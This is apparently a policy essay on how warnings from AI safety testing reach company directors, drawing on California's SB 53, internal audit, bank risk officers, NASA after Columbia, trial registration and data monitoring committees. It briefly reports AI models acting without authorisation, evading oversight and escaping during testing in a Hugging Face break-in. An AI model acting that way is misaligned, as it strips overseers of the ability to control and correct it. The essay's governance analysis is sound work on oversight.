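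About a week before Albanese spoke, OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation, work together or evade oversight. The framework covers many more incidents than SB 53 does, including the one in Australia. But a deadline that a company sets itself has little legal force. If OpenAI included the deadline in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, it could be fined for missing it. Otherwise, it could miss or change the deadline without breaking SB 53.

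### Employees who report a danger

When a regulator has to rely on a developer's summary of its evaluations, an employee who has seen the transcripts can correct it. SB 53 forbids AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the Act. These employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone above them at work, or a similarly protected colleague who has the power to investigate.

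This protection covers only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester would probably qualify, but the danger she reports must arise from a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. Three bad trials out of forty might fall far short of that. She would have a stronger case if the company had published a misleading account of the trials, because she could then report a breach of the law. LawAI points out that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who does this.

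SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, even though AI companies often use them to test models, or outside evaluation firms. Evaluators also aren't among the people to whom an employee can safely report, so an employee who took her transcripts to METR or Apollo without permission couldn't rely on these protections if the company dismissed her.

If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can also order the company to pay her lawyers. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which won't deter a company with $500 million in revenue. The threat of a lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, but it protects only employees who are willing to sue.

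Large developers must also provide a channel for these employees to report concerns anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This is the nearest thing in SB 53 to an independent reporting line, because an executive can't keep a report from the board by deciding that it isn't serious. But the quarterly rule only covers reports made through the channel. It doesn't cover ordinary emails, which is how two OpenAI employees warned executives about monitoring.

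If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company may withhold the report from that person, but the other directors must still receive it. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever used disappearing emails to keep his memo from Altman. A channel like this would have let an employee with evidence that Altman had misreported a required safety review reach the independent directors without going through him. The report would also have gone to Greg Brockman, who was a director too, unless it accused him as well.

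The exception removes the duty to show the report to the accused person but doesn't forbid anyone to do so. California's legislature also didn't specify who should run the channel. If the staff who run it answer to the chief executive, they may have to handle an accusation against the person who decides their pay. A colleague who receives the quarterly report could also tell the chief executive about the accusation. An anonymous employee might then be easy to identify, because only a few people may have seen the transcripts she describes.

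## Which safeguards limit a gatekeeper, and how well do they work?

Whoever runs the reporting channel that California requires can filter the reports. Most safeguards share this weakness, because each puts another person between the evidence and the decision-maker. They can still help a lot if that person has nothing to gain from the release and doesn't depend on anyone who does.

### A second route to the board

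An independent reporting line makes it harder for a gatekeeper to withhold a warning, delay it, reword it or keep the person who raised it away from the directors. In the earlier example, a serious warning had a 33 per cent chance of getting past five managers. Suppose the tester can also tell an auditor who reports straight to the board and passes on 80 per cent of serious warnings. If the two routes fail independently, both fail 13 per cent of the time (0.67 × 0.2), so the chance that the warning arrives rises to 87 per cent.

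Most of this gain comes from the new route being short. Even if the managers never passed on a warning that the auditor missed, a warning would still have an 80 per cent chance of getting through. If executives pressured the auditor into passing on only one warning in five, the chance would fall further, to 46 per cent for the two routes together. Neither route helps with a warning that nobody voices, so if testers keep three warnings in ten to themselves, the 87 per cent falls to 61.

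Large companies usually create such a route through an internal audit function, a team that checks how well the company manages its risks and reports to the board. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of audit tells it how far to trust that report. At an AI company, auditors could ask why staff test for some abilities and not others, sit in when developers discuss a worrying result, and check whether teams follow the safety framework in practice or only complete the paperwork.

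Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention in other industries. These links are mostly correlations, and they may arise because well-run companies hire better auditors. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of internal audit at leading AI developers, and Schuett found no sign that any of them had an internal audit function.

Gomez and colleagues compare ways to set up auditing but don't measure how well each works. Auditors who read policies and interview managers cost little and cause little disruption, but they may approve a sound procedure that nobody follows. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, for example, had written policies for handling security incidents in 2017, when hackers exploited a known flaw that staff had failed to fix. Auditors who want to check evaluation results need the transcripts and logs, which are among the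 most sensitive material a company has. Gomez and colleagues say that auditors without this access should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

Audits can also lag behind model releases. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out roughly every 110 days, so three could be released between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about half the gap between models.

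### Risk officers in banks

Banks provide better statistics on whether internal checks work. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) scored risk management at 74 large American banking groups. A group scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its five best-paid executives and earned a lot relative to the chief executive, and if the directors overseeing risk had banking experience and met often.

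Groups with high scores in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities during the financial crisis and had a smaller share of bad loans. Between 2000 and 2008, when a group's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk, a measure of how much its shares lost on the market's worst days, fell by about 0.6 standard deviations on average. The published version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* covers 1995 to 2010 and also links high scores with lower tail risk.

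This is still an association. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between banks, and they tried to account for the effect of past risk on later controls. But a bank that grew more cautious for some other reason might both cut its risks and promote its risk officer.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a better test possible by requiring listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk near the thresholds, and one comparison gave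 weak evidence that the officer increased it.

Both findings can be right, because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how powerful the risk function was, while the later study tested whether creating the required posts made a difference. A bank can appoint a risk officer to satisfy its regulator and then ignore him. But if the first result arose because cautious banks tend to have strong risk functions, the second is the better guide, and it is discouraging. Both studies measured banks' risks, mainly through share prices, rather than what their directors knew.

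An AI company that announces a new safety officer has therefore given outsiders little evidence that anything will change. Outsiders would learn more from knowing whether the officer can take test results to the directors alone, who sets his pay and who can dismiss him.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing all seven aboard. Foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers had wanted images of the damage, but managers cancelled a request for them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a safety culture under strain and overconfident, bureaucratic managers. It had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the "silent safety" system at the time of the Challenger accident, which had lacked staff, independence and authority.

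The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003) called for an independent technical authority. According to Spaceflight Now, only this authority could waive technical standards, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters, not the shuttle programme, would fund it. If such an authority had existed before Challenger, Lawrence Mulloy's six waivers would probably have needed the agreement of someone who was not responsible for delivering a launch.

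SpaceRef reported that NASA set up the authority, and that the task group checking NASA's return to flight thought the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations. Seven members of the group added a much harsher statement about NASA's leadership.

An independent reporting line can ensure that a leader hears an objection, but not that he agrees with it. In June 2006, at the final review before a shuttle flight, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching because foam might still break off the fuel tank. Unlike his predecessors in 1986, the administrator, Michael Griffin, heard the objection directly from the people who held it, but he overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew safely in July.

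More recent evidence is less encouraging. In June 2024, two astronauts flew to the space station on Starliner, a Boeing capsule that had thruster trouble as it approached. NASA said in February 2026 that its wish to have two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Investigators heard of people berating safety engineers with their microphones muted, and of a climate in which dissent was ignored, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. NASA didn't at first classify the flight as a mishap, although the cost was more than a hundred times the $2 million threshold. NASA's administrator blamed this on concern for the programme's reputation.

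NASA's statement doesn't mention the technical authority, so it isn't clear whether the authority failed or managers bypassed it. NASA did take the cautious side of one important argument when it brought the capsule home without the astronauts. These cases all come from one agency, and they can't show how the flights would have gone without the authority.

AI companies would probably benefit most from copying the control over exceptions. If staff want to drop a planned evaluation or rerun a failed one under easier conditions, they should need approval from someone who isn't paid from the product team's budget.

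### Listing the tests in advance

An auditor can't ask for a result he doesn't know exists. A register of tests, fixed before anyone runs them, shows which results are missing, and managers then have to explain why. It also stops people from changing the measure of success afterwards.

In 2022, Erick Turner and his colleagues updated their 2008 study of antidepressants by examining 30 trials of four newer drugs. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials not to be positive. Journals had published seven of those 15 as not positive, compared with three of 36 for the older drugs. The published effect size was 0.29, against 0.24 in the FDA's files, so the journals exaggerated the benefit by about a fifth, down from a third in the earlier study.

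In between, leading medical journals had begun refusing to publish trials that weren't publicly registered, and a 2007 American law had required companies to register many trials and post the results. Registration probably helped, but Turner's comparison can't prove it, because the drugs were different and the scandal over the earlier trials may have changed companies' behaviour by itself.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found a similar pattern in 2015 among large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of the trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with 2 of 25 published later, after public registration began. This too is an association and doesn't show that registration caused the drop, since new treatments may have had less room to improve on good existing ones.

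Registers also fail when nobody reads them. A team led by Ben Goldacre compared the measures reported for 67 trials in five leading medical journals with those the researchers had specified in advance. Only nine trials matched. The rest omitted specified measures or added new ones without disclosure, and some journals resisted printing corrections.

An AI company could register each evaluation with its set-up, number of attempts and scoring rule. But staff could first try many set-ups privately and register only those that look good. The register needs to be checked against a second list that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, such as an automatic log of every run on the model. Staff must also be free to add tests when they notice something odd, as long as they mark them as additions. Even then, a register doesn't stop the company from planning an easy test from the start.

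### Letting someone else see the data first

A drug company running a large trial usually doesn't know how its patients are doing. A monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians sees the results for each group while the trial continues, and can recommend stopping it. This limits the company's ability to delay the results or summarize them selectively, because people outside the company see them before anyone inside can decide how to present them.

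At the end of November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive was praising torcetrapib, a heart drug on which the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars. Two days later, the trial's monitoring committee told Pfizer that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer abandoned it that day. Without a committee, Pfizer might still have abandoned the drug, but its managers would first have had time to look for a more favorable interpretation of the data.

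Committees can also correct a summary. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine was 79 per cent effective in an American trial. The committee monitoring the trial, which had seen newer data, warned within a day that the company might have used outdated figures, and American officials published the warning. AstraZeneca then revised the figure to 76 per cent. The change was small, but ordinary readers could not have known to ask for it because they had not seen the newer data.

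How well a committee works depends on its members. In Merck's trial of the painkiller Vioxx, the committee saw more heart problems among patients taking the drug and let the trial continue. NPR reported in 2006 that the committee's chair held Merck shares. That doesn't prove his shares affected the decision, since the committee thought the comparison drug might be protecting patients' hearts. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004.

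All of this is evidence from cases. Researchers can hardly leave half of all dangerous trials unmonitored to see what happens.

At an AI company, transcripts could go to an outside panel as the trials finish, before any manager has a score to explain. The panel's work would be harder than that of a clinical trial committee counting deaths, because someone has to judge whether a transcript is dangerous. Developers also need test results to fix their model, so the panel would do best with a separate set of trials the developers haven't seen.

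### Reporting channels

A hotline or anonymous form helps when a gatekeeper has cut off access, because an employee can use it without her manager's agreement. Kyle Welch and Stephen Stubben, who also worked on the study of secondhand reports, examined such channels at American listed companies in 2020. They found that more reports were associated with fewer government fines and lawsuits, so a high number of reports does not necessarily mean a lot of misconduct. In an earlier summary for Harvard Business Review, they estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in reports was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and about 20 per cent smaller settlements over three years.

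Perhaps managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before anyone sues, or companies that treat their staff well may get both more reports and fewer lawsuits. The study shows only an association, but it makes a low number of reports less reassuring. A director who hears that the safety channel received no reports all year should ask whether staff trust it.

A tester who reports a problem anonymously may still be easy to identify. Schuett suggests internal audit as the contact point because it is independent of management. An auditor can also hide the source of a tip by collecting the transcripts during a routine check. Serious reports would have to reach the board immediately, because a quarterly update may arrive after the launch.

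### Organised disagreement

A board can have all the facts and still hear only one interpretation of them. The political scientist Alexander George addressed this problem in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), which proposed that American presidents hear advisers argue for competing options before deciding. This guards against reframing, because each side can challenge the other's description of the evidence.

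George thought that inviting everyone to speak works only if the advocates have roughly equal information, staff and influence, the president takes part, and there is time for a real argument. He wanted a neutral official to manage the process, strengthen the weaker side and bring in someone to argue for any option nobody had taken up. The official shouldn't also push his own policy, because he would then become another gatekeeper.

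George drew on historical cases, so his evidence can't separate the effects of the method from the effects of the presidents who liked it. Experiments give some causal support. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students work on a company's problems. Groups that built disagreement into their discussions produced better recommendations than groups told to reach a consensus, though the consensus groups enjoyed the work more. The students had no product to launch and no careers at stake, so the effect may be weaker in a boardroom.

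The argument can also become a formality. Lyndon Johnson's officials came to treat George Ball, who opposed escalation in Vietnam, as their resident dissenter. They could listen to him politely, feel that they had considered the other side, and carry on. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups came up with better solutions when a member really disagreed than when one only played devil's advocate.

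Before an AI release, the case for delay should come from someone who believes it, if anyone does. That person would need the raw results and as much time to prepare as the product team. Giving them only five minutes at the end of the meeting would mostly protect the people who had already decided from criticism.

### A board for models inside the company

A model can do damage before its public release, so *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes reviewing advanced models before employees can use them. An Internal Deployment Team would test the model and write a report. A separate Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then decide who, if anyone, could use the model internally and for what. The board could later review how staff were using the model, check who still had access and ask for new tests.

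This mainly prevents delay, because bad results would reach a decision-maker before many people depended on the model. But the board would learn about the model chiefly from the team's report, so the team would become the new gatekeeper. Stix and colleagues would let the board consult outside experts when it is unsure. The board might never feel unsure after reading a smooth report, which is a good reason to give it the transcripts as well.

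One proposal is to fill an outside board with independent experts or, for models that raise national security concerns, government officials. Its proponents admit that such a board may fail if others can overrule or disband it, and they cite what happened to OpenAI's directors in 2023.

No company has tested the proposed board in this form. The proposal borrows from rules for handling dangerous pathogens and chemicals, so the argument for it is by analogy. OpenAI's newer procedure, which requires a safety review before employees use a model, is similar but leaves the decision with the company. Neither the board nor OpenAI's procedure would necessarily have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because the models involved escaped during testing. The board would also need a say over the conditions under which staff train and test a model.

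### What the safeguards cost

Delay is the most obvious drawback. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit could have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the methods. He argues that such a delay may be in a company's own interest. Alphabet, for example, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This argument may not persuade executives who expect a competitor to launch soon.

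Letting more people read the raw results also raises the risk of a leak, but companies can reduce that risk without refusing access altogether. According to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI let Apollo Research read the private reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. An in-house auditor can also inspect the most sensitive records and leave the rest to outside specialists.

Adding safeguards also produces more false alarms. If five independent checks each object to 10 per cent of safe models, 41 per cent of safe models will draw at least one objection. Directors who hear objections that often may start approving models despite them, like the managers who got used to damaged O-rings.

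Schuett recommends coordinating the different checks and combining their reports where possible, so that the board doesn't tire of reading them. But whoever combines the reports decides what to leave out. It would be safer to combine only the routine findings and let each body send serious objections to the board separately, in its own words.

The hardest drawback to notice is capture, in which managers gain influence over the people examining them. Schuett notes that senior executives often find informal ways to influence auditors, even when the auditors formally answer to the board. The auditors may hope for a better job in the company or get tired of being unpopular. Directors can make capture harder by meeting the head of audit without executives present and setting his or her pay themselves. Outside evaluators can also check the head of audit's work.

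### One release with every safeguard in place

Suppose a company with all these safeguards plans to launch a model in eight weeks. The tester again finds three dangerous trials out of forty and suspects that a broken tool caused two of them.

| Week | What happens | Where the release could still stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tester registers forty trials and a scoring rule | Nobody stops it yet, but a missing trial will now show |
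| 2 | An outside panel receives the transcripts and sees three failures | The panel can recommend a halt until someone repeats the trials |
| 3 | A report to the internal deployment board blames the tool for all three | The board can ask the panel and keep the model from staff |
| 5 | A manager's summary for the directors mentions "no significant problems" | An auditor can compare it with the register and alert the directors |
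| 6 | The tester uses the reporting channel because nobody has repeated her trials | The directors can intervene if the report reaches them before launch |
| 7 | A colleague who opposes the launch presents the transcripts at the release meeting | The chief executive can postpone |
| 8 | The safety committee reads the summary beside the objections | The committee can delay the release |

Only the internal deployment board, the chief executive and the directors can hold the model back on their own authority. The other safeguards make those people more likely to learn of a danger. But if the tester had never included the set-up that revealed the danger, the register would be complete, the auditor would find no discrepancy and the model would probably launch on time.

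The committee still has to decide what the three failures mean. Suppose the tester repairs the tool and only the third failure remains unexplained. That failure suggests that the model is dangerous in about one trial in forty. Forty clean repeats wouldn't settle whether it is, because a model that fails at that rate has a 36 per cent chance of passing all of them. With 120 repeats, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The directors can delay the launch until she has run all 120, or they can launch knowing that their own experts object, as Griffin did.
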